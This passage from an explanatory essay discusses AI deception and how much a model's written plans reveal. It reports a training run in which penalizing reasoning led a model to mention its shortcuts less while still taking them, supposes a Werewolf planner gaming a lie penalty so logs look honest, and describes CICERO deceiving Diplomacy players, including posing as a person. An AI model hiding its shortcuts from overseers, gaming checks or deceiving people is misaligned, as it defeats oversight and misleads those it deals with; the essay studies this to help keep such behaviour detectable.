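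Training can also make a plan less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google (October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of the shortcuts it took that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who read only the reasoning could have mistaken this for a large improvement. Google cited the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

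A separate planner could learn to do something similar. Suppose developers penalize a Werewolf planner whenever its instruction contradicts its role predictions. The planner could avoid the penalty by lying less, but it could also change its predictions to match its lies, or leave an accusation out of the instruction if the speaker tends to add one anyway. Either of these last two changes would reduce the lies in the log without reducing the lies the other players hear. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem with predictions by training the predictions only on the players' real roles. Developers who want to keep a plan useful as evidence should be similarly careful about using it to calculate rewards.

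### Concealment in games and elsewhere

A Werewolf agent that can't hide its role plays poorly, and all players expect to be deceived about roles. *we need to talk about cicero* argues that lying in such a game is banal at worst. Its greater concern is developers who describe deception as a change of mind, because the same habit would be dangerous with more serious systems.

*AI Deception* takes the behavior itself more seriously, because CICERO misled people despite its makers' efforts to keep it honest. The paper recommends that regulators treat AI systems capable of deception as high-risk or unacceptable, and that the law require AI systems to identify themselves. According to AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024), Meta didn't contest the findings about CICERO but called the system "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the work in its products.

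Bakhtin and colleagues also wrote that, outside the game, the technique behind CICERO could help an agent teach someone a skill or defraud them. They called for more research on safeguards, such as requiring bots to disclose that they are bots, before anyone used the technique in the real world.

The experiment depended on players not knowing which games included CICERO, because they might have treated a known program differently. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the team didn't identify those games until the study was over. The girlfriend story was therefore a different kind of deception from the broken promise to England. Diplomacy players expect opponents to break promises, but these players had not agreed to let a program pose as a person in that particular game.
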